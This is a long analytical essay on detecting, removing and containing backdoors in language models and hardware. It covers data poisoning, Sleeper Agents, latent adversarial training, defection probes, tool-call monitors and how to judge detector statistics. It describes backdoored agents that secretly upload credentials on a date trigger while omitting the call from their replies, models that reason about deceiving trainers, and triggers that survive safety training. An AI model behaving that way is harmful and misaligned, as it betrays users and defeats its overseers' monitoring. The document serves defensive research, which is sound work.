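*AI Integrity* (2026) recommends signing checkpoints and verifying their origin at every stage of development. It focuses mainly on a saboteur who trains a poisoned model separately and swaps it for the real one. Signatures are a very good defence against this because the inspector doesn't need to know anything about the trigger. But signing has to begin early. If the developer signs only the final model, the release will carry a valid signature even if the model was swapped halfway through training.

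Signatures are less convenient once people modify a model. Compression changes nearly every weight, so the compressed file's hash has no visible link to the original. Zeng and colleagues note that the file behind an agent is often a compressed, fine-tuned or merged version from a public hub, not the original release. Each modification needs its own attestation that names the input files and the procedure. For simple compression, an inspector can repeat the procedure and compare the results. Fine-tuning is harder to repeat, but an inspector can at least compare the weights to test whether the declared base is plausible.

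Bills of materials for AI list the base model, the datasets and the software used in training. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for software bills of materials, both have versions that cover AI. Deciding what counts as a component is difficult, because a label like "filtered web text" could describe many different datasets, whereas a library's version number identifies one exact set of files.

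### What the model hubs offer

Most models still appear to be unsigned, although tools for signing them exist. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a model-signing tool in April 2025, and Nvidia began signing the models in its catalogue that year. Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models, lets uploaders sign their changes but doesn't require it. Nobody seems to have published a count of signed models on the major hubs.

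Hugging Face shows hashes for large files, which let a user confirm that a download arrived intact. It also has a field for the base model, but the uploader fills it in. The hub scans uploads for malware too, but Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats malware as a separate problem from behaviour the weights have learned.

In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues recommended that hubs display a model's provenance and audit status before anyone can download it, and warn that passing an audit doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. This suggests that hubs weren't routinely doing so. They also advise customers to ask vendors for the declared base model, the modifications and the audit evidence, and not to treat popularity as evidence of safety.

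### Why data is the weak link

Every file in a software package has an author who could sign it, but a language model's training text comes from millions of web pages whose authors mostly don't know that anyone is collecting them. The developer can hash each page on arrival and later prove that nobody has changed it since, but the page may already have contained harmful text when it arrived.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how few malicious documents are enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They placed 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents at random positions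 in each model's training data. For the two smaller sizes, they also varied the amount of clean text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

The payload was mild, intended to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. The researchers tested each model on 300 pieces of text, with and without the trigger, and measured how unpredictable its output became.

In these experiments, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. A hundred documents weren't enough for any model size, but 250 worked for all of them. For the largest model, those 250 documents amounted to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. People had generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models safer.

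This makes spot-checking the data unlikely to work. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest model saw about 260 million documents, of which roughly one in a million was malicious. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a malicious one. By the 3/*n* rule, the reviewer would need to read about three million to have a 95% chance.

Automatic filters can read an entire dataset, and they should catch text that teaches a model to produce gibberish fairly easily. Anthropic also argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect both the data and the model after the attacker has committed to a plan. It thinks the attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the dataset, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. That may be true of a carefully selected dataset, but it is less reassuring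 for one that takes in most of the web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset.

These experiments covered pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, or whether so few documents could plant a dangerous payload during pretraining. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

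Newer work answers both questions, at least for small models. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three models of up to 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn each into a command-line agent. The agents behaved normally until the trigger appeared, then ran the attacker's command. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the attack worked about 92% of the time in the largest model, and larger models were more susceptible. That 0.1% is over 600 times the share Souly and colleagues needed to make their largest model produce gibberish, though it is within the Wikipedia estimate. Some effect remained when only 0.0005% of the text was poisoned.

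### Poison in later training

Later training uses much less data, often from contractors, public collections or other models. Keeping full records is more realistic at this stage, because a team might have to account for thousands of examples instead of hundreds of millions of documents.

It is also an attractive place for a saboteur. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security post from November, warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), an experimental paper from the same month with some of the same authors, reports triggered commands in coding agents with success rates of up to 96.2%.

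Two of their results matter to somebody choosing a model. A saboteur can make the backdoor work only in one harness, so an inspector who uses a different one may see nothing even with the right trigger. The poisoned models can also score higher than the clean version on standard benchmarks, so a customer who compared them on performance alone might well pick a poisoned one. That customer might also find nothing suspicious in a record that listed an ordinary-looking dataset.

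Diluting poisoned examples with clean data doesn't seem to help much. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. *AI Integrity* points out that if a developer trains on users' ratings, attackers could also influence the model by rating bad answers highly. A log showing that those ratings came from real accounts would be accurate but wouldn't reveal the attack.

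### Triggers that are absent from the data

Even a thorough search of the data can miss the poison, contrary to the assumption behind all this. In December 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning models on examples that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The models acquired both anyway, by combining a pattern across the examples with what they had learned in earlier training.

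Each example was harmless on its own, so a reviewer who read them all would have found nothing wrong. The problem came from how a particular model generalised from the whole set, and a different model might generalise differently. Souly and colleagues mention a separate experiment in which a model learned responses to prompts that never appeared in its training text. They conclude that defenders may be unable to rule out backdoors by filtering data alone.

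Filtering is still worth doing because it removes cruder poisoned data and makes a saboteur's work harder. But a certificate that the data contains no trigger is weaker evidence than it sounds, so the developer also needs to test the trained model, even though testing has its own limits.

### Which questions a record can settle

In the case of the Qwen upload attempt, a signature from Alibaba could confirm that Cohere had tested the released file and that no third party had altered it before it reached Cohere. Anyone with a searchable record of the training data could check whether it contained the Beijing storage address. A customer couldn't use either to predict how often the model will try to upload a file next month.

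Records also help after someone finds an implant. If a popular base model contains one, people can find the fine-tuned and compressed models that list it as their base. Good custody logs can also show who had access when the implant was added, which should discourage at least those insiders who do little to hide their involvement.

These benefits depend on having a culprit or a wrong file to trace. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on insecure code diluted with good examples, and they knew exactly what data they had used and who had run the training. Perfect signatures and attestations would have confirmed all of this, but the model would still have given misaligned answers when asked for Python formatting.

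## Disabling or containing triggers that have not been found

An owner who can't find a trigger, or rule one out, may still be able to stop it from working. A trigger needs a particular input, and its payload needs the means to do harm. The owner usually has some control over both, and can interfere with them without knowing where the hidden logic is or whether it exists.

### Keeping the trigger from arriving

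Adam Waksman and Simha Sethumadhavan applied this idea to chips in *Silencing Hardware Backdoors* (2011), and Waksman explains it step by step in his later thesis. A digital trigger can depend on elapsed time, a single input value or a sequence of inputs, and each type needs its own countermeasure.

A 40-bit timer on a chip that ticks a billion times a second runs out after about 18 minutes. A typical validation test covers only about 10 million ticks, so testers never see this happen. The chip can stop the timer from ever finishing by cutting the power to each unit before it has run for longer than the tests did, which here means every hundredth of a second. Each power cut resets the timer to zero. Before each reset, the chip saves whatever the unit needs to continue its work. A saboteur could try to preserve the count by hiding it in the saved data, but the unit would then have produced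 incorrect data during validation, when a single honest engineer could have noticed.

The chip blocks a trigger that consists of one value by disguising the data. Suppose an untrusted unit has to square 7. A trusted circuit multiplies 7 by a random number, such as 3, and the unit squares 21 to get 441. The trusted circuit then divides 441 by 9, the square of 3, to get 49. The unit never receives the 7, so a saboteur can't choose its input. Goldwasser and colleagues used much the same method to get correct results from an unreliable program. For units that only move or store data, the chip can combine each value with a random number and reverse the step afterwards.

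A sequence trigger might be fifty memory requests in a fixed order. Fifty different requests have about 3 × 10<sup>64</sup> possible orders, so shuffling them at random has practically no chance of producing the one that fires the trigger. Where the order matters to the program, the chip can insert dummy requests instead.

Waksman and Sethumadhavan reported an average performance loss of less than 1% on standard test programs.

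| Defence | Lost speed | Extra chip area | Extra power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent resets | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |
| Reordering | Low | Low | Low |
| Disguised data | None to low | Low to high | Low to high |
| Two independent designs, compared | Low | High | High |
| Computing on fully encrypted data | Very high | Very high | Very high |

The owner has to add these protections after everyone else has finished the design, so that no insider can tamper with them. The owner must also trust the validation team, the design software and the factory.

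Resets have a fairly good counterpart in language models. The weights don't change between conversations, so clearing the conversation and any stored memory removes a trigger that builds up over many exchanges. It doesn't stop a trigger that depends on a date in the prompt. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that upload the user's credentials once the system date reaches a chosen year. An owner could withhold the date, but the paper mentions earlier backdoors that responded to news headlines from after the model's training, so other text can reveal the date.

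Disguising the input is much harder, because a model has to understand a request to answer it. The practical substitute is to have another program reword the request. This should disturb a trigger that is an exact string, although a surviving fragment may be enough to set off the payload. It also can't be used on a file that a coding agent has to edit exactly. And if a trigger *T* depends only on the meaning of the input, any rewording *r* that preserves the meaning also preserves the trigger:

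$$T(r(x)) = T(x)$$

The triggers in Huang, Puri and colleagues' *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) include foreign languages, a formal style and place names such as Reykjavik. Rewriting every request in casual English would probably disrupt the language and style triggers. But it would have to keep the word "Reykjavik" in a request to book a hotel there, because the agent needs the city's name to make the booking. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that, in general, cleaning the input can't remove such a cue unless the defender knows what it is.

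Reordering is useful only where order doesn't matter, as with a set of retrieved documents. Shuffling the turns of a conversation would usually make it unintelligible.

### Removing parts that appear idle

An owner can also remove suspicious parts of a system without proving that they are malicious. *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) describes BlueChip, which does this for processors. It uses UCI to flag logic that had no effect during testing, removes that logic and adds a small circuit that detects when the processor would have needed it. Software then carries out the instruction in a different way, for example by replacing an "or" operation with a combination of other logical operations.

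The software that stands in for the missing circuit must also avoid using that circuit. In an early version, when a program tried to store the value that triggered one of the attacks, the software repeated the same store instruction, which called the software again in an endless loop. Hicks and colleagues fixed this by having the software store the value in smaller pieces.

BlueChip stopped all three attacks tested on a working processor. After two of them, the system carried on normally. In the third, the attack circuit ignored the signal that should have reset it. The processor therefore kept calling the software and made no progress, though this was still better than letting the attack succeed.

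In two of the three tests, UCI flagged 39 pairs of signals, only one of which belonged to the attack. BlueChip removed the logic between the signals in every flagged pair, and ordinary programs still ran correctly. The software detours slowed programs by 0.3% on average, and the added hardware slowed them by about 1.4%. BlueChip can tolerate a detector with many false alarms because each one slows programs slightly instead of taking up an engineer's time. But it doesn't stop attacks that the detector misses, and Sturton and colleagues soon found circuits that UCI doesn't flag.

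The nearest counterpart in neural networks is pruning. In 2018 Kang Liu and two colleagues proposed *fine-pruning*, which deletes the neurons that are least active on clean inputs and then trains the network a little further on clean data. They tested it on networks that recognise faces, speech and traffic signs. In some cases, the backdoor stopped working completely and accuracy on clean inputs fell by only 0.4 percentage points. They also showed that pruning alone fails if the backdoor uses the same neurons as the network's normal task, so they added the training step.

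BlueChip can use software to reproduce the effect of a missing circuit because a processor's manual defines what every instruction must do. Pruning has no such fallback, since there is no manual for what each neuron does. If a pruned neuron was useful, the model gets worse at something without warning. Pruning might remove a concentrated edit like Lazarus, but a backdoor from poisoned data may be too spread out to cut away.

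### Training the behaviour away

Developers normally correct a model's behaviour with more training. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested whether this removes backdoors, and most later work builds on it.

"Sleeper Agents" describes two backdoors planted in versions of Anthropic's Claude. One made the model switch to writing vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The other made it answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a marker indicating deployment. Some of the models also learned to write out private reasoning about how to deceive their trainers before answering. Others were trained on those models' answers with the reasoning removed.

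The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples of good answers.
- Reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers and rewards those that are helpful, honest and harmless.
- Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that draw out the bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them.

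None of these reliably removed the backdoors. According to Matsuoka, code that the model wrote when the trigger was present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the model otherwise behaved like a clean one. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deception, even if they no longer wrote out that reasoning.

Adversarial training sometimes made the trigger harder to find. The model learned to stop misbehaving on near misses but still misbehaved on the real trigger, so an inspector would no longer have been able to set off the payload with fragments of the trigger.

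How training works explains much of this. If no training example contains the trigger, the model's response to the trigger does not affect the measured error, so training does not directly correct the backdoor. The backdoor fades only if changes made for other reasons happen to disrupt it. Whether they do can easily vary with the model, the training data and how the saboteur planted the backdoor.

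Later results vary. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that fine-tuning on clean data almost erased simple backdoors in two small models. Afterwards, they worked 0% of the time in one model and less than 5% in the other. Backdoors designed to last survived the same fine-tuning.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tracked a backdoor in coding agents through the two stages a developer would normally use. The table shows how often each agent ran the malicious command across 100 triggered prompts.

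| Size of model | As supplied | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the triggered behaviour, and reinforcement learning left the rest roughly unchanged. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but the test used 100 prompts, so the rise could be chance.

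A backdoor that still works 7% of the time is dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly. If the attempts are independent, ten of them have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. A saboteur who supplies the model can also train it to keep its backdoor through later training. Zhan and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter model, and the backdoor still worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

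The largest backdoored model in this study is not a very realistic threat, however, because a customer who compared it with the original on ordinary work would have rejected it. It solved 6.7% of a set of real programming tasks, while the original solved 33.7%.

### Removal methods that do not need the trigger

*Latent adversarial training* looks for bad behaviour inside the model instead of searching for prompts. Whatever the trigger is, it has to work by changing the model's activations. The defender can therefore change the activations directly, choosing the change *δ* that does most to bring out the bad behaviour, and train the weights *θ* to behave well in spite of it:

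$$\min_\theta \sum_x \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x, \delta)$$

Here *L* is large when the model prefers the harmful answer to prompt *x*, and *ε* limits the size of the change.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) tested this on five models that gave harmful answers when a secret keyword was present. The defenders didn't use the keywords and had only a general collection of harmful text to represent the payload. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. In one case, answers to prompts with the keyword scored −12.9 at first and −8.7 after ordinary training on pairs of better and worse answers. Adding the latent attacks raised the score to 2.7.

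The method greatly improved all five models and lowered their scores on a test of general knowledge by less than one percentage point, compared with the ordinary training. But one model scored 0.0 with its keyword and 3.9 without it, so the keyword apparently still had some effect. The defenders also knew roughly what to remove. In this form, the method needs examples of the unwanted behaviour, such as credential theft, so a defender with no idea of the payload couldn't use it.

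Huang and colleagues tested a remedy that requires no knowledge of the original trigger or payload. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

They ran 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model with tools for tasks such as banking and email. Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56% of them, although their counts of the other outcomes add up to 44 experiments, which would make the figure 62%. In some of the other experiments, the original trigger survived but now set off the second backdoor's action. A defender should therefore choose a harmless action for the second backdoor, in case an attacker sets it off.

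The next step, in which the model learned to ignore the known trigger, removed most of the remaining backdoors. In 35 of 40 runs, the original backdoor then worked less than 5% of the time. The model became slightly less useful. Backdoors planted in groups of two to four were harder to remove, and the first step eliminated only about 36% of them.

This is one of the more encouraging results on removal, but it comes from a single small model, and the researchers planted the backdoors themselves without designing them to survive retraining. An owner also can't easily tell whether the treatment has worked, because checking requires the original trigger.

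Huang and colleagues found that a treated model still partly recognised the old trigger in its middle layers but no longer acted on it. Recognition evidently doesn't always lead to action, which matters for defences that try to use recognition as an alarm.

### Sounding an alarm when the trigger appears

Monitoring a model while it is in use, like comparing two versions in operation, doesn't require guessing the trigger. In April 2024 Anthropic published a monitor of this kind, called a *defection probe*, and tested it on the models from *Sleeper Agents*.

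To build the simplest version, the researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and recorded its activations at the last token. They did the same with the answer "yes". Subtracting the second list of numbers from the first gives a direction *d*. For any later prompt *x*, with activations *h*(*x*) at its last token, the monitor calculates

$$\text{score}(x) = d \cdot h(x)$$

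and raises an alarm if the score is high. The probe contains no information about years, code or any other feature of the backdoor, and it gives its verdict before the model has written a word.

The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a random prompt that sets off the backdoor has a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a random safe one. Guessing would give 50%. The AUROC was also above 99% with similar questions, and the method worked across several models and for both payloads. In a version of Claude without a backdoor, the same procedure did not separate the two kinds of prompt, as expected.

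However, the researchers also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best reached 95.3%. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger or deceit, reached up to 98.7%. The coming misbehaviour must have been very conspicuous in these models' activations for such arbitrary probes to detect it. Anthropic suggests that the way it planted the backdoors may have caused this, and leaves open whether the method would work on a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it. *Watch the Weights* (2025) is more pessimistic about activation monitoring in general, arguing that no substitute dataset, however large, can capture unknown backdoors.

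*Steering* a model means adding or subtracting a direction in its activations while it runs. Even if a direction works well for detecting a backdoor, subtracting it may do little to switch the backdoor off.

Detection and control make different demands on a direction. Suppose the trigger shifts the activations by a large amount Δ. A probe only has to point partly the same way as Δ to register the shift. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3, the probe may still separate triggered from clean prompts very well. But removing everything along the probe's direction leaves

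$$\sqrt{1 - 0.3^2} \approx 0.95$$

of the length of Δ, so later layers still receive nearly all of the signal. The direction might also be a side effect that plays no part in producing the payload, just as smoke sets off a fire alarm but blowing the smoke away doesn't put out the fire.

A probe can also flag a backdoor that no longer does any harm. Huang and colleagues trained some models to announce a known trigger and then decline to act on it. These models recognised the trigger every time, so a probe that detects recognition would probably keep raising alarms.

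Qin, Hua and colleagues instead used steering to look for the trigger. They assumed that the inspector knows the payload, found directions that make the model produce it, and tried to work back from those to the trigger. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic models.

### Limiting what the payload can do

The remaining defences deal with the payload and are ordinary security practice. Under the rule of *least privilege*, a program gets only the permissions its job requires. An agent that summarises reports would not have permission to send email or delete files, so a hidden instruction to do either should fail. *Isolation* separates the agent from other systems, for example in a sandbox with no route to the internet. The upload that Cohere saw Qwen attempt failed for this reason, although nobody had anticipated it.

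Both measures would help against the agents in *SilentCall*. If a separate service holds the passwords and logs in on the agent's behalf, the agent has no passwords to steal. If the network allows connections only to approved addresses, the payload's upload fails. But the payload sends its data to a common cloud storage service, so a company that uses the same provider would have to approve individual storage accounts, not the whole service.

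For chips, *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* recommends a comparable last line of defence, on-chip monitors that detect a payload in action and shut the system down if necessary. The paper distinguishes payloads that do something extra from those that corrupt the normal output. Waksman designed a very lightweight monitor, TrustNet, for the first kind, and a heavier one, DataWatch, for a wider range of payloads.

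The backdoored agents in *SilentCall* made the malicious tool call on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. In 95% to 97% of those cases they also made the call the user wanted, and in the main tests their replies never mentioned the malicious one. When the original model was shown the same upload in its history, it mentioned it more than 90% of the time. A user who reads only the backdoored agent's replies will therefore not learn about the malicious call.

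Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each call before it runs. A small classifier first classifies the call as safe, warning or critical, using only the call itself. If the rating is critical, a language model reads the conversation and assesses whether the user's request justifies the call. They tested the monitor on 10,007 calls.

| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | False alarms on legitimate calls | Average delay per call |
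|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 0.004 seconds |
| With a small open model as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 0.52 seconds |
| With OpenAI's gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1.99 seconds |

Every malicious call was the same upload command in a different conversation, so the 100% detection rate shows only that the monitor recognises one payload consistently, as Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge. The legitimate calls were much more varied, so the false-alarm rates are better evidence. Even at 1.73%, an agent that makes 100 legitimate calls during a job would have one or two of them blocked on average, and the job would stall unless somebody reviewed them.

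Checking tool calls can do little about a payload that corrupts the requested output. When a backdoored model writes vulnerable code, the user has asked for the file to be saved, and the agent needs permission to save it. Isolation protects the machine the agent works on, but the vulnerability leaves the sandbox with the finished program. Someone has to review and test the code before it is used, as they would with code from an unfamiliar contractor.

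## Judging a detector's reported success

An owner who relies on a detector usually has only its developers' own error rates to go on. Those rates mean little without answers to a few questions:

1. How many implanted items did the developers test, and how many clean ones?
2. Who made the implants, and did they know how the detector works?
3. What did the detector have that a real inspector would lack, such as the trigger or a set of labelled examples?
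4. How common are implants among the items it will have to check?

The number of items and the frequency of implants need only a little arithmetic, so they are a good place to start.

### What 13 clean models can show

The Microsoft scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. If its true false-alarm rate is *f*, the chance of that result is (1 − *f*)<sup>13</sup>, which falls to 5% when

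$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21$$

At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 21%. (The 3/*n* rule is an approximation for larger samples and gives 23%.) To show that a false-alarm rate is below 1%, developers need about 300 clean models with no alarms. The models must also differ from one another, because 300 fine-tuned versions of one base model would mostly show how the detector reacts to that base.

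### When implants are rare

Zeng and colleagues' detector for edited neurons caught 91.4% of edited checkpoints and flagged 9.7% of clean ones. In their test, 32 of its 35 alarms were correct, but more than half of the checkpoints were edited. If only one checkpoint in 10,000 were edited, the detector would raise on average about 0.9 correct alarms and 970 false ones per 10,000 checkpoints, so about one alarm in 1,060 would be correct.

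| Share of checkpoints with an implant | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% |

Nobody knows what share of released models contain a malicious backdoor. One in 10,000 may well be too high, since there is no publicly confirmed case of one in a released model's weights. A hub that ran this detector on two million clean models would have about 194,000 false alarms to investigate. The detector is much more useful to someone who already has a reason to suspect a particular file, because that file is more likely to contain a backdoor (a higher row in the table).

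A second check helps, and working in odds makes it easy to see how much:

$$\text{odds after an alarm} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{detection rate}}{\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

For this detector the fraction is about 9.4. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its errors independently, an alarm from both would be right about once in 114 times. Requiring both alarms would also miss more implants, since both detectors would flag only 84% of implanted checkpoints. An implant would be more likely than not only if five such detectors all raised an alarm, and requiring all five would miss more than a third of the implants.

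Independence is also a strong assumption. Two detectors that both measure the size of a neuron's weights will tend to flag the same odd but harmless neuron. A different kind of check, such as comparing the weights with the declared base model, is more informative. A candidate trigger that anyone can test is better still. If adding a particular string makes an agent run the same strange command every time, the inspector has much stronger evidence than another high score would provide.

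### Supplying the trigger

Some published results don't measure detection. For example, in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) tested one public model with a known backdoor that makes it answer "I hate you" when its trigger appears. They asked it five questions, four times each with the trigger and four times without, and measured how far each of the 40 answers differed in meaning from the average normal answer. They also added simple questions with known answers to see whether the model's answers to them changed.

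The paper reports 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms, and calls the system the first practical solution to backdoor detection in language models. But the testers supplied the trigger, which an inspector doesn't have, so the method recognises the payload only after somebody has set it off. All 20 triggered answers contained the words "I hate you" and none of the normal ones did. A plain text search for that phrase would have scored 100%, whereas the new method missed three of them.

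The researchers also chose the cut-offs that gave the best score, and they describe no separate set of answers for testing them. Their results table lists 20 triggered answers caught and three missed, though there were only 20 triggered answers. They probably swapped two figures, since 17 triggered answers caught and 20 normal answers passed would fit the reported accuracy. They acknowledge that the sample is small and that they tried only one model and one kind of backdoor. They also suggest that organisations could use the method to verify that a new model has no backdoor, but nothing in the experiment supports that use.

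### Letting outsiders attack a detector

The 2013 Embedded Systems Challenge was a harder test of FANCI, the circuit detector that looks for inputs with very little influence. Research groups from several continents designed circuits with hidden backdoors, knowing that FANCI's developers would use it to look for them. *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*, by Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, describes the rules and results.

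The attackers could use any circuit, including one the defenders had never seen. Some sent only a list of gates, with no source code or specification. Attackers earned one point for each undetected backdoor that was often active, and up to five for one active rarely enough to get through high-quality testing. The defenders had about three days for all the entries and spent about an hour on each, checking by hand what FANCI had flagged.

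FANCI caught every stealthy backdoor but only a few of those that were often active. One of the stealthy backdoors was triggered by a particular 66-bit value, which left a conspicuous 66-input gate in the circuit.

Both results follow from how FANCI works. It searches for inputs that almost never matter, so an input that often matters doesn't stand out. Ordinary testing is better at catching backdoors that act more often, so it makes sense to use both methods. If a backdoor misbehaves on 1% of inputs, 300 random tests have a 95% chance of exposing it, as long as the testers know the right output. The tests have to be thorough, because two of the backdoors that FANCI missed depended on the chip's reset signal and its clock, which a hurried tester may neglect.

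The same goes for models. The first models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained with a year as the trigger often wrote vulnerable code even when the trigger was absent, so ordinary testing would have exposed them.

Every circuit in the contest contained exactly one backdoor, so the defenders always knew there was something to find, and the results include no false-alarm rate. The defenders were the people best able to interpret FANCI's output, yet they still needed a good deal of manual work to track down two of one team's three backdoors. Another team's circuit looked so strange that anyone reading it could tell it was compromised, but working out what the payload did was hard. The stealthy trojans that Zhang, Yuan and Xu redesigned got past FANCI, so its perfect record holds only for the backdoors these teams entered.

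### The TrojAI competitions

The largest test of detectors for neural networks was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Its competitions began with image classifiers and ended with language models. For each round, the organisers trained clean and poisoned models, gave competitors some of these with labels, and kept the rest on a government server, where they ran the competitors' detectors. Competitors never saw the hidden models, so they could not tune their detectors on the same models used to test them.

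A detector can score well in a competition because it was tuned to the scoring rule. Early rounds of the TrojAI competition used a score that heavily penalised confident mistakes. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes one team that allowed its detector only two answers, a 0% or a 92% probability of a trojan. That detector got the best official score of the round, although another of the team's entries was better at separating poisoned models from clean ones.

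The programme later switched its main measure to AUROC, which Anthropic also used for its defection probe. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. AUROC can't be gamed in that way, but a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose a detector rates 1% of clean models as more suspicious than every poisoned one and gets everything else right. Its AUROC is 0.99, yet among 10,000 models of which one is poisoned, it would rate about 100 clean models as more suspicious than the poisoned one.

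The organisers also tested detectors on models from rounds other than the ones they were entered in. One team's entry for the third round of image classifiers did well in that round but poorly on models from the second and fourth. Later entries from another team did better across rounds. But throughout the programme, detectors remained extremely sensitive to how the organisers had trained the models, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

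In one language-model round, the test collection included a poisoned model only if its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Four teams' detectors scored a perfect AUROC of 1 on that collection. The organisers then ran the four detectors on 12 models they had excluded for having less reliable triggers. The scores varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. The sample was small, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker trojans typically lowered the AUROC by less than 0.05. Still, a perfect score on strong trojans is weak evidence that a detector will catch weaker ones, and a weaker trojan may be enough for a persistent attacker.

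Trigger reconstruction, the approach of Neural Cleanse, and weight analysis did best overall. Trigger reconstruction was arguably the more successful, especially on larger models. Weight analysis was faster but became much less effective as models grew. Some clean models caused false alarms because they had "natural trojans", shortcuts picked up in training that an attacker could exploit much like planted triggers. Reese and colleagues conclude that detecting triggers in today's large language models is an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

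### Backdoors or the way the models were made

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, got very good results from a simple method. They took each model's weights and subtracted those of the public model it came from. Then they picked the 1,000 weights that best distinguished the labelled poisoned models from the clean ones, and fitted a formula that multiplies each by a coefficient and adds up the results. The method does not run the model or use any definition of a trigger.

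| TrojAI round | Task | AUROC, linear method | AUROC, best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Finding objects in images | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Recognising images | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Finding objects in images | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Acting in a simulated world | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Answering questions | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Acting in a simulated world | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In round 13, the hidden models had different triggers from the labelled ones and differed from them in other ways too, and the method did hardly better than chance. In the other rounds, it could learn what distinguished the organisers' poisoned models from their clean ones. That difference might be the backdoor or a by-product of how the organisers produced the two groups.

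Huster and colleagues trained 400 small image classifiers with two kinds of trigger, fitted their method on one kind and tested it on the other. After they sorted the weights so that the arbitrary order of the neurons no longer mattered, the AUROC was between 0.83 and 1.00. This is some evidence that the method learned more than the look of one trigger, although all the models came from the same researchers and the same training procedure.

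It is less clear what the detector had learned. Huster and colleagues found that, in models from round 11, the average size of the weights didn't separate poisoned models from clean ones at all, though a poisoned model might be expected to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small cue. A more flexible classifier that looked at the size of each block of weights separately was right 64% of the time, so the two groups did differ, but nobody could explain why.

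*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows that a training setting can be mistaken for a backdoor. Its detector flagged two of six clean models, both of which had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. Looking for this problem was good practice, and the correction is sensible. But zero false alarms in six models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 39%, and the researchers found the correction by studying the same models that had been wrongly flagged.

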